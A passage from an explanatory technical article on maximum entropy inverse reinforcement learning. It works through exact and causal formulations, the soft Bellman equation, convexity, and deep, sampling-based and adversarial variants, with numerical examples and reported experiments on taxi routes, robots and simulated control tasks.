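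Snoswell and colleagues rederive the model by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence and compute the formula's probabilities exactly for all trajectories up to a maximum length L. For each state and step, a forward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths leading there, and a backward pass adds up those of all the paths onward. Multiplying the two sums and dividing by Z gives the probability of being in that state at that step. For the second junction in the left-turn example without the detour, this is 0.434 × 1.434 / 1.623 = 0.384, as before. The method also accepts features of actions and transitions, whereas the earlier algorithms must be modified to handle anything other than features of states.

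Trajectories of different lengths need separate backward calculations, so the amount of computation grows with L². Snoswell and colleagues reduce this to L with what they call a padding trick. They add a waiting state that gives no reward and that the agent can enter at any time but never leave. Each shorter trajectory spends its remaining steps there, so all trajectories have the same length and one backward calculation is enough for all of them. In the left-turn example, the direct route gains one step in the waiting state. That step multiplies the route's exponentiated reward by exp(0) = 1, so the route probabilities stay the same.

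They timed both versions on randomly generated maps based on FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice on a grid. They repeated each test 30 times on a laptop, using ten demonstrations per run. Padding made the program about 10 times faster on 4-by-4 grids and about 100 times faster on 8-by-8 grids.

Snoswell and colleagues also tested whether the method recovers useful rewards. On three small problems with known rewards, they generated demonstrations from an optimal policy, learned a reward from them, and found the best policy for the learned reward. They measured the loss by adding up, over all states, how much less this policy earned under the true reward than the optimal one. The loss fell as the number of demonstrations grew. On FrozenLake it did not reach zero, because even the optimal policy reaches the goal only about 82 percent of the time. When they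 removed the demonstrations that failed to reach the goal, the loss fell to zero.

With 50 unfiltered demonstrations on FrozenLake, the exact method had an average loss of 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the 2010 revision. The demonstrations were also more probable under the exact method's rewards, with a log-likelihood of −133, compared with −336 for the 2008 algorithm and −365 for the revision. Moves on FrozenLake have random outcomes, so these results don't show how much the approximation matters on a road map, where drivers usually end up on the road they choose.

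Snoswell and colleagues used GPS records from 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal, collected in 2013 and 2014. The full dataset has more than 1.7 million trips. They matched trips to a map of 292,604 road segments and 594,933 turns, and discarded those that were very short, contained loops, left the area or had poor data, which left 19,359. After dropping trips with more than 400 segments, they trained on 13,551 and tested on 5,808. The features were the distances driven on roads, grouped by number of lanes, road type, speed limit and toll status.

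Each model predicted the most likely route for every test trip. Snoswell and colleagues measured how much of the predicted route's length lay on the taxi's actual route, and how much the two routes' feature totals differed. They compared the exact method with the 2008 algorithm, a baseline that always took the shortest route, and a MaxEnt model with random weights.

| Model | Median distance matched | Median feature gap |
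|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 64.3% | 0.84 km |
| Shortest route | 50.5% | 1.00 km |
| 2008 algorithm | 31.4% | 178 km |
| Random weights | 27.1% | 220 km |

The exact method clearly beat the shortest route on distance matched, but training took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. The 2008 algorithm's result is harder to interpret. The longest trip in the data was 29 km, and each kilometre counts towards four features, so a gap of 178 km is possible only if the predicted route was at least 60 km long. This means that for at least half of the test trips, the predicted route was more than twice as long as the longest real trip.

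This looks like a complete failure to learn sensible weights, whereas Ziebart and colleagues' predictions in Pittsburgh matched 79 percent of the distance on average. The cities, features and measures differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap may exist because Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model only to a fixed set of reasonably good routes, which limited the role of long loops. The Porto experiment does not separate the effect of long loops from that of approximate gradients.

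## What changes when actions have uncertain outcomes?

The formula P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z assumes that the expert can choose a trajectory. But a driver aiming for an exit in heavy traffic can choose only an action, and the trajectory that follows also depends on the other cars. Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation for such cases in 2008. In 2010 they introduced causal MaxEnt IRL, which Gleave and Toyer described in 2022 as the most popular formulation of IRL.

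### Luck as a choice

Suppose an expert chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a gamble, which gives a reward of 3 or −1 with equal probability. Both actions have an expected reward of 1.

In the 2008 derivation, chance settles the outcome of every action before the expert moves. Each action then has a fixed result, so the usual formula applies. The expert takes the gamble with probability e³/(e + e³), or 88 percent, if it is going to win, and 12 percent if it is going to lose. Averaged over the two cases, the modelled expert takes the gamble 50 percent of the time, but it wins 88 percent of the gambles it takes, as if it could see the result in advance.

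In larger environments, chance can settle the outcomes in far too many ways to average over. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same however the outcomes fall. This gives the shortcut

P(τ) ≈ exp(R(τ)) × (probability of the outcomes in τ) / Z.

The assumption fails badly here because the partition function is 22.8 if the gamble wins and 3.1 if it loses. The shortcut gives the safe action a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻¹ = 10.23. Under the shortcut, the gamble is therefore chosen with probability 10.23 / (2.72 + 10.23) = 0.79, and it wins 98 percent of the time when chosen.

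| Model | Safe action | Gamble that wins | Gamble that loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over settled outcomes | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| 2008 shortcut | 21% | 78% | 1% |
| Causal MaxEnt IRL | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the outcome's probability into the exponent, where ½ becomes −log 2. The formula then works as if the expert could choose to win by giving up 0.69 units of reward, which is worthwhile when winning gives 2 more than the safe action. Bad outcomes barely lower the gamble's probability, because an exponential cannot fall below zero. If the reward for losing drops from −1 to −100, the gamble's average reward falls to −48.5, but its probability under the shortcut is still 0.79.

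The published 2008 algorithm uses the shortcut in its backward pass but the true odds in its forward pass. The shortcut makes the modelled expert gamble 79 percent of the time, and half of those gambles win in the forward pass. The average payment there is 1, compared with 2.52 under the formula. This inconsistency is one reason the algorithm's feature expectations are only approximate.

### Randomness of the world and randomness of choice

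The entropy of a whole trajectory combines the unpredictability of the environment with that of the expert. The chain rule, which builds up the entropy of a sequence one item at a time, separates them:

H(trajectory) = Σ H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) + Σ H(Aₜ | Sₜ).

Here S and A are states and actions, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The sum over states measures the randomness of the world, and the sum over actions, called the causal entropy, measures the randomness of choice.

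In the example, let p be the probability of gambling. The causal entropy is that of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The gamble's random outcome adds one more bit whenever the expert gambles, or p bits on average. With no rewards, the total is highest at p = 2/3, where the three possible results are equally likely. Osa and colleagues call the entropy added by the outcome "bonus entropy", and maximising it favours actions with random outcomes even when all rewards are zero. The causal entropy alone is highest at p = 1/2. The 2008 shortcut also gives 1/2 when all rewards are zero, because it multiplies by the outcome probabilities. Its error appears only when outcomes differ in reward.

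The word "causal" refers to what the expert knows when acting. In the general definition, which Ziebart and colleagues took from work on communication channels with feedback, each action may depend on all the states and actions so far but on nothing later:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A | S), conditions on later states as well as earlier ones, so it measures how uncertain the actions remain once all their outcomes are known.

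Causal MaxEnt IRL takes the transition probabilities as given. Among the policies that match the expert's feature expectations, it chooses the one with the highest causal entropy. The worst-case guarantee on log loss still holds for this policy when the forecaster sees only what has already happened, but it does not hold for the 2008 approach when outcomes are random.

### The soft Bellman equation

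The derivation again uses Lagrange multipliers, but it now sets the slope to zero for each action probability instead of each trajectory's probability. An action's probability comes out proportional to the exponential of the expected reward from that point on plus the expected entropy of later choices. The 2010 theorem expresses this as a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

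π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The sum in the first line runs over possible next states s′, and the sum in the second runs over actions. The soft Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected soft value of the next state. The soft value has the same form as before, and the policy π is proportional to exp(Q). With discounting, γ multiplies the expected next value. At the last step, Q is just the immediate reward. (Economists reached the same equations independently.)

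The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning methods, has the same first line, but its second line is V(s) = max Q(s, a), and its policy always takes the best action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the soft equations become the ordinary ones as the temperature goes to zero.

In the example, both actions have a soft Q of 1, so each has probability 0.5. The soft value of the choice is log(e + e) = 1.69, whereas its ordinary value is 1. The extra 0.69 is the entropy of an even choice between two actions, measured with natural logarithms.

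This bonus also affects earlier decisions. Suppose an earlier action leads to this choice half the time and otherwise yields nothing, while its alternative yields a certain reward of 0.5. Under the ordinary Bellman equation, the two actions have equal value. The soft Q of the uncertain action is ½ × 1.69 = 0.85, so the causal model gives it a probability of 59 percent. The model averages over random outcomes and includes the bonus for the options the expert will have later.

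The 2008 shortcut replaces the expected soft value, Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′). The replacement is never lower than the expected value, and it is higher whenever the possible next states differ in value. For the gamble, it gives 2.3 instead of 1. When every action has a certain outcome, the two expressions are equal, and Gleave and Toyer prove that causal MaxEnt IRL then reduces to the original method.

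The fitting procedure is the same as before. The backward pass uses the soft recursion, and the forward pass uses the true transition probabilities.

Luck in the demonstrations can make the expert's averages impossible to match. If a recorded expert took four gambles and won three, the average payment was 2, but every policy in this environment has an expected payment of 1. The gradient would stay at 1 and the weight on payment would grow forever. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by also using the known transition probabilities to compute the expert's averages, which then depend on the recorded actions but not on how the gambles turned out. Allowing a small mismatch also works in general, but here the allowed mismatch would have to be at least 1.

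### In which variables is the problem convex?

In a convex problem, a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Ziebart and colleagues describe the causal entropy problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it "is not convex in general". Both are right because they describe the problem in different variables, which can change whether it is convex.

Gleave and Toyer's variables are the probabilities of each action in each state at each step. Feature expectations depend on products of these probabilities, so the problem is not convex, and the average of two policies that match the data may not match it. Suppose a driver passes a bakery only after turning left at two junctions in a row. Turning left with probability 0.25 at the first junction and 1 at the second takes the driver past the bakery on 25 percent of mornings, and so does swapping the two probabilities.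 Averaging the two policies gives a probability of 0.625 at each junction, which takes the driver past the bakery on 39 percent of mornings.

Ziebart and colleagues optimize over the probabilities of whole action sequences, each conditioned on the states revealed along the way. Expected features are linear in these probabilities, so averaging two solutions that match the expert's expected features gives another that also matches them. In *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Chen and Ziebart use the same kind of variables to estimate an unknown environment under a known policy. They point out that there are very many of these variables and solve for the Lagrange multipliers instead.

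A smaller set of variables, called an occupancy measure, also works. It records how often the expert is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Dividing the frequency of a state and action by the frequency of the state gives the policy's probability of taking that action in that state. In the bakery example, averaging the two policies' frequencies gives a driver who turns left with probability 0.625 at the first junction and 0.4 at the second, and so still passes the bakery on a quarter of mornings.

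Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, prove that for games with very many players the problem is non-convex in policies but convex in occupancy measures. They adapted a technique that Zhou and colleagues used in 2018 for ordinary MDPs. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the result to long-run average rewards and shows that each feasible policy corresponds to exactly one feasible measure. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex after such a change of variables.

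Leaving the world's randomness out of the entropy also makes the computation easier. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), finding the policy with the highest total trajectory entropy, which includes that randomness, is a non-convex problem even in an MDP.

In practice, programs find the reward weights θ by minimising V(start) − θ · c, where V(start) is the soft value of the start state and c is the expert's feature expectations. For any fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is linear in θ. The soft value is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex. Gleave and Toyer show that this search is the same as maximum likelihood if the outcomes in the demonstrations occur exactly as often as the transition probabilities predict. A finite set of demonstrations rarely satisfies that condition, so the likelihood can have several peaks even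 though this minimisation problem is convex.

### Learning from a noisy helicopter pilot

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The simulator was linear and the penalty for a flight was quadratic, so large deviations from the hovering point were penalized disproportionately. The optimal controller for such problems has a known formula. To imitate an imperfect pilot, the researchers added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each.

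They learned one cost function from these flights with causal MaxEnt IRL and another with maximum margin planning, the method of Ratliff and colleagues. They then computed the optimal controller for each learned cost, flew it in the simulator and measured its average cost under the true cost function.

The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly. Ziebart and colleagues attribute this to noise in the pilot's demonstrations, since no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The controller from causal MaxEnt IRL did better than the demonstrations. They state that with a quadratic cost this controller is always at least as good as the demonstrated behaviour, and often better, because it can minimise the learned cost without reproducing the pilot's noise.

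This is good evidence that the method can learn from imperfect demonstrations, but the setting suited it well because the true cost had the form the method assumed and the pilot's errors were random noise around optimal control. The comparison does not include the 2008 formula, so it does not test the new treatment of chance. The same paper tests this in a pursuit game, where the causal model predicted the players' moves consistently better than the older approach.

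The paper also covers experts who see only part of the situation. In its example, a simulated mechanic works on a car that will not start, and can either repair a part or test it to learn its condition. The features are the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on how often each action had followed earlier ones, even when it had a tenth of the training data.

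### A defence of the older formula

The 2008 shortcut rested on an assumption about the partition function that Ziebart and colleagues made for convenience. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the same formula without it. Snoswell and colleagues start from q(τ), the product of the transition probabilities along a trajectory, which describes the environment's own dynamics. They then look for the distribution p that matches the expert's features and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q:

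D(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) log (p(τ) / q(τ)).

The divergence grows as p departs from q. Setting the slope of the Lagrangian to zero gives log p(τ) = log q(τ) + θ · f(τ) + constant, and so

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z.

This justifies the formula as the solution to a precise problem. Relative entropy IRL, a 2011 method by Boularias and colleagues, solves the same problem, but its q includes a baseline policy as well as the dynamics. Snoswell and colleagues use this connection to adapt that method's sampling procedure, which does not need known transition probabilities.

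The derivation does not remove the risk-seeking, because p may still change the odds. By the chain rule, the divergence has two parts:

D(p‖q) = −(causal entropy) + (divergence of p's outcome odds from the true odds).

The 2008 formula minimises the sum of the two parts, so it distorts the odds somewhat when that helps to match the features. If p must keep the true odds, the second part is zero, and minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the causal entropy. Between the 2008 and 2010 papers, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already moved towards this approach in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. They maximised entropy relative to the uncontrolled dynamics and averaged over next states, though their printed recursion appears to lack a logarithm.

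The same issue arises in control as inference, which plans by inferring which actions are probable given a good outcome. Assuming a good outcome also makes lucky transitions more probable, so the resulting plans are too optimistic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this optimism an artifact and describes how to remove it by allowing only distributions that keep the true transition probabilities. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) shows that those probabilities then cancel out of the objective, leaving reward and the entropy of the actions.

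Distorted odds also undermine the guarantee that a learner who matches the expert's features will perform as well as the expert. Suppose the safe action pays 2, the gamble still pays 3 or −1, and the expert always plays safe. In the distribution closest to the environment's dynamics with an average payment of 2, the learner gambles 47 percent of the time and wins three quarters of those gambles. A learner who gambles that often in the real environment wins only half of the gambles and earns an average of 1.53. Under the causal model, the learner can approach an average of 2 only by gambling less and less, which brings its behaviour closer to the expert's.

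## How does it work with neural networks and unknown environments?

The 2008 and 2010 algorithms require the reward to be a weighted sum of features that someone has chosen in advance. The program must also visit every state and have a model of where each action leads. For driving routes, a road map provides the states and the result of each action, and miles and left turns often cover much of what the reward needs. Neither requirement is met when a robot arm learns to slot a plate into a dish rack, because nobody knows which features make a placement gentle or exactly how the plate will behave when it touches the rack.

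Dividing the arm's movements into steps does not help much. A grid with N points along each of d dimensions has Nᵈ states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses this growth as the curse of dimensionality. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, so even ten values for each give 10¹⁴ states, far too many to compute the partition function exactly.

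### A neural network as the reward

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the first demand by replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, a chain of simple functions with adjustable parameters. The network takes the features of a state and outputs its reward.

The gradient splits into two factors. The first is how the log-likelihood responds to the reward of each state, which is the expert's visitation frequency minus the model's. The second is how that reward responds to the network's parameters θ:

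gradient = Σ (expert's visits to s − model's visits to s) × (slope of R(s) with respect to θ),

where the sum runs over states. If the expert passes through a state more often than the model predicts, the update pushes its reward up. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, computes the second factor by working from the output back through the layers. When the reward is linear, the slope of R(s) is just the list of features φ(s), and the formula gives the familiar difference in feature expectations.

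Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on a grid called Binaryworld, where each cell is randomly red or blue. Nine features record the colours of a cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of these features can reproduce this reward, because a weighted sum, averaged over all patterns with the same number of blue cells, changes by the same amount with each extra blue cell. The reward instead rises at four, falls at five and returns to zero at six.

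The demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30 percent random actions mixed in. From 128 of them, the network reconstructed the reward map accurately, while linear MaxEnt IRL could not. A rival method based on a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar features have similar rewards, gave inaccurate rewards for unseen patterns. On Objectworld, an older test where the reward depends on distances to coloured objects, the Gaussian process matched the network with fewer demonstrations.

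With the network, the method loses two of its guarantees. The log-likelihood can have several peaks as a function of the network's parameters. A zero gradient no longer means that the model matches the expert's averages, only that no small change to the parameters would improve the fit. The method also does not address the second demand, because each update still runs the backward and forward passes over every state.

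A large network can also have far more parameters than a small set of demonstrations can determine. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a much smaller non-linear reward. It treats a state's features φ as a point in space and learns a single other point θ. The reward is −½d², where d is the distance between them. In ordinary flat space, squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, so features cannot affect one another's influence. In hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with radius, the distance is

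d = arcosh(√(1 + |θ|²) √(1 + |φ|²) − θ · φ),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The features now interact, so the appeal of standing near one museum exhibit can depend on how close another is.

The researchers fitted this reward to the paths of visitors in a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, using the visitor's position and the distances to 13 exhibits as features. They used 18 paths for training, four for tuning and four for testing. A more strongly curved version of the reward, with 15 parameters, predicted the test paths and their end points better than a network with 1,601 parameters. Four paths are too few to establish which model is better, but the hyperbolic reward also outperformed the network on Objectworld, where the researchers repeated each test 16 times.

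### Approximating the reward near the demonstrations

For continuous actions such as steering and braking, the partition function is an integral over every possible sequence of actions. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) avoided this integral by approximating the total reward near each demonstration with a quadratic function. The exponential of a quadratic with a peak is a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula.

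Let u be the demonstrated actions, d the number of values in u, g the slope of the total reward with respect to them, and H the table of its second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. The approximate log-likelihood is

log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where |−H| is the determinant of −H. The first term is negative near a peak and penalises rewards that the expert could have increased with a small change of action. The second favours rewards with a sharp peak at the demonstration.

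Suppose a driver chooses a distance x from the centre of the lane, in metres, and the reward is −½kx². The gradient is g = −kx and the second derivative is H = −k, so the log-likelihood is −½kx² + ½ log k − ½ log 2π. Over many observations, the log-likelihood is highest when k equals 1 divided by the average of x². A driver who is typically half a metre off centre gets k = 4, and one who is typically a quarter of a metre off gets k = 16, so more precise driving implies a stronger preference for the centre. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

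The formula depends only on what is near the demonstration. This can be an advantage, because people often do well locally and badly overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route. In a navigation test with demonstrations of this kind, their method converged to the correct policy and a grid-based version of MaxEnt IRL did not. However, when an expert has chosen the best overall route, the method does not use that information.

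Levine and Koltun also recorded people in a driving simulator with continuous steering, throttle and brakes. They learned rewards from sixteen 13-second examples of aggressive, evasive and tailgating driving, then compared the resulting driving with human examples they had held back. The aggressive reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the humans. The tailgating reward matched human speed less closely, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3.

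The method requires a known, deterministic environment, trajectories of fixed length and smooth features. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) calls the accuracy of the quadratic approximation "questionable" for complex costs. It instead generates trajectories with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a trajectory slightly in the direction that increases the reward and adds random noise.

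### Estimating the model's averages from samples

An engineer who can't write down how a robot's surroundings behave can often still let the robot try things. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used such trials to estimate the gradient. Their model is the one that Snoswell and colleagues later connected to the 2008 formula:

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z,

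where Q is the probability of a trajectory when a baseline policy acts in the real environment.

The gradient needs the average features under P, but the robot cannot sample from P directly. Importance sampling solves this by drawing trajectories from some other policy π and correcting for the difference. Each trajectory gets the weight

w(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) × (probability of its actions under the baseline) / (probability of its actions under π),

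and the model's average is approximately Σ w(τ) f(τ) / Σ w(τ). The environment's transition probabilities appear in both P and the sampling distribution, so they cancel. The robot's trials stand in for the missing model.

In the earlier example with routes of 0, 1 and 2 left turns, the exponentiated rewards at the solution are 1, 0.434 and 0.189. If the baseline and the sampling policy both choose evenly among the routes and three trials cover each route once, the estimated average number of left turns is (0.434 + 2 × 0.189) / 1.623, or 0.50, which is correct. If the trials instead cover the direct route twice and the one-turn route once, the estimate is 0.434 / 2.434, or 0.18.

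Boularias and colleagues tried this on a 50-by-50 grid where moves succeed 70 percent of the time and the top right corner gives a reward of 1. They used ten demonstrations of 100 steps. With only ten more trajectories of random actions, the method learned a reward similar to the true one. MaxEnt IRL, given an inaccurate transition model estimated from sampled trajectories, failed to learn the reward at the goal, and the resulting policy earned an average reward of zero. The researchers used the true transition probabilities to compute the best policy for each learned reward, so the test measures reward learning, not the harder task of acting without a model.

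When outcomes are random, though, the method keeps the 2008 formula's bias towards lucky outcomes.

### Improving the samples along with the reward

Random trials work on a small grid because some of them reach useful places. A robot arm that applies random forces may never put a plate in the rack. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore trained the sampling policy while they were learning the reward. With N demonstrations τᵢ and M samples τⱼ drawn from a distribution q, their estimate of the average log-likelihood is

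(1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) − log[(1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)].

They write it with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The expression in square brackets estimates the partition function, and R can be a neural network.

If q stays fixed, the estimate of the partition function can be wrong. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible trajectories, and only one succeeds. Success earns R and failure earns 0, so the true partition function is exp(R) + 999. If q picks evenly among the trajectories, 100 samples have about a 90 percent chance of containing no success. The estimate is then 1,000 whatever R is, so the program can make the demonstrations look ever more likely by raising R without limit. Now suppose q picks the successful trajectory half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the failures. A typical set of 100 samples contains about 50 successes, each with weight 2 × exp(R), and 50 failures,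 each with weight 1,998. With an even split, the average is exp(R) + 999, which is the true value.

The best choice of q is proportional to exp(R), which is the distribution of the maximum entropy policy for the current reward. Since R changes during learning, q has to change too. Guided cost learning repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the new trajectories to the collection.
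2. Update the reward with all the trajectories so far.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward, with a limit on how far it can move.

Most earlier methods solved the whole planning problem after each change to the reward. Finn and colleagues took only a few steps of policy improvement each time, which is enough because the importance weights correct for a sampling policy that is not yet optimal. They also found that with small batches the objective could grow without limit, as in the example, unless they included the demonstrations among the samples.

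The researchers tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided its arm by hand to give 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks, placing a plate in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup. A cost function that the researchers had written by hand for the first task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

| Method | Plate in rack | Pouring almonds |
|---|---|---|
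| Relative entropy IRL | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, controller trained with the reward | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new controller for the finished reward | 100% | 34% |

Relative entropy IRL used the same kind of neural network and at least as many samples, so the improvement probably comes from adapting the sampling policy. Policies trained with a simpler reward without hidden layers never succeeded at pouring.

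The last row weakens the case for calling this reward learning. When Finn and colleagues kept the learned pouring reward and trained a new controller for it, the robot succeeded only a third of the time. They concluded that for complex skills the reward explains the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the controller and discard the reward. Discarding the reward gives up the main advantage of inferring one. The system also needed additions to the core method. Gleave and Toyer point out that the reward's design and two extra penalties, one of which encouraged the reward to rise steadily during each demonstration, made the system particularly suitable for tasks with a goal to reach.

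### Telling the expert from the imitator

Guided cost learning has a close relative in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. The generator learns to make this harder. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

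where p is the probability of x in the real data and q its probability under the generator.

In IRL, the demonstrations are the real data and the sampling policy is the generator. The program can compute a trajectory's probability under its own policy, so the discriminator has to learn only p, the trajectory's probability under the distribution that produced the demonstrations. Under MaxEnt IRL, p is exp(R)/Z, and the learned function can absorb the constant log Z. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* proves that MaxEnt IRL is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the generator's probabilities as an input.

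Judging whole trajectories turned out to work badly. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a discriminator overfits easily and gives the policy little to learn from. Their method, adversarial IRL, judges one state and action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a neural network and π is the current policy. The program trains f to separate the expert's actions from the policy's and trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D simplifies this reward to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Its sum over a trajectory is the total of f plus an entropy bonus, the same objective as in causal MaxEnt IRL.

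Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 62 percent of the time, and f has settled at log 0.62. If the policy turns left only 30 percent of the time, D is 0.62 / 0.92, or 0.67, and the policy receives a reward of log(0.62 / 0.30), or 0.73, for turning left. The reward shrinks as the policy turns left more often, and reaches zero at 62 percent, where D is one half.

At that point f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is the soft Q of the action minus the soft value of the state. This is called the advantage, and it mixes the expert's reward with the layout of the training environment. To separate them, Fu and colleagues split the function into

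f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb the differences in value between states and leave the reward in g. Whether g remains valid in a different environment depends on further conditions, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the original one, that the true reward depends only on the state.

One of the original tests used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a standard control task. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy that Fu and colleagues had trained on the task's true reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

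| Policy | Score on Ant |
|---|---|
| Expert | 1537.9 |
| GAIL | 1358.7 |
| Adversarial IRL | 1238.6 |
| Discriminator on whole trajectories | 460.6 |
| Random actions | −108.1 |

Adversarial IRL came within about 20 percent of the expert's score, and it scored slightly higher than the expert on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would learn from people.

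### Relatives that do without a separate reward

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It also trains a policy against a discriminator, but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier without the special form above. When the policy matches the expert, that classifier outputs one half for every state and action, so it contains no information about the expert's preferences. Adversarial IRL's discriminator also outputs one half, but its formula explicitly includes π, so f must still equal the logarithm of the expert's probabilities.

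According to *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from IRL by adding a particular penalty on the reward function, then deliberately skipped finding the reward because they wanted only the policy. GAIL suits someone who needs to reproduce behaviour in the same environment.

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the contest between two networks. It learns only the soft Q function, which also determines the soft value V and the policy. The reward comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

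r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

In the left-turn example, turning left at the start has a soft Q of −0.474, and the second junction has a soft value of 0.360. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.834, the weight that the gradient method found for a left turn. The reward can therefore be recovered from Q, but when outcomes are random, this requires an estimate of the average next value. In their 2026 survey of dynamic discrete choice, Rawat and Rust see promise in a related approach that combines temporal-difference learning, which updates values from observed transitions without a model, with two-step estimation methods from econometrics.

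### Inferring a goal from one demonstration

Another way to make the problem manageable is to consider fewer rewards. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, assume that the expert is trying to reach some particular state. The unknown reward then reduces to an unknown goal g, and Bayes' rule gives its probability after one demonstration:

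P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) × exp(R_g(τ) − log Z_g),

where R_g(τ) is the demonstration's total reward if g is the goal.

The partition function Z_g corrects for how easy each goal is to reach. Suppose two goals are equally probable beforehand and a demonstration earns a reward of 2 under either. If log Z is 3 for the first goal, because many trajectories reach it, and 1 for the second, then the demonstration makes the second goal e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the first. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an existing method that omits this correction can systematically misidentify the expert's policy.

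Before it sees any demonstration, their agent sets itself goals in places it has rarely visited and practises reaching them. It learns by contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that come later in a trajectory from states picked at random. A second network learns to predict the goal from the agent's own trajectories, for which the goal is known. Those trajectories already reflect how hard each goal is to reach, so the predictions can account for Z_g without the agent ever computing it. Given one demonstration, the agent infers a goal and heads for it, with no further training.

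Wantlin and colleagues report that this outperforms earlier methods for imitating from one demonstration, including on tasks without a single goal state. The method is limited by its reliance on goals. A preference for driving smoothly, for example, concerns the whole journey rather than where it ends, so the analyst would have to build smoothness into the description of a state.

### When does training converge?

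When the reward is linear, outcomes are deterministic and calculations are exact, the log-likelihood has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches with suitable step sizes. For the inner calculation, Gleave and Toyer cite a proof that repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation converges to a unique solution whenever the discount factor is below 1. Relative entropy IRL also has a concave objective for linear rewards, but the program maximizes a sample-based estimate of it.

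In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), Zeng, Li, Garcia and Hong analysed an algorithm that improves the policy and the reward together, alternating one step of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. They proved that it approaches a point where the gradient is zero, at a known rate. That point solves the maximum entropy problem if the reward is linear, but may be only a local optimum if the reward is a neural network.

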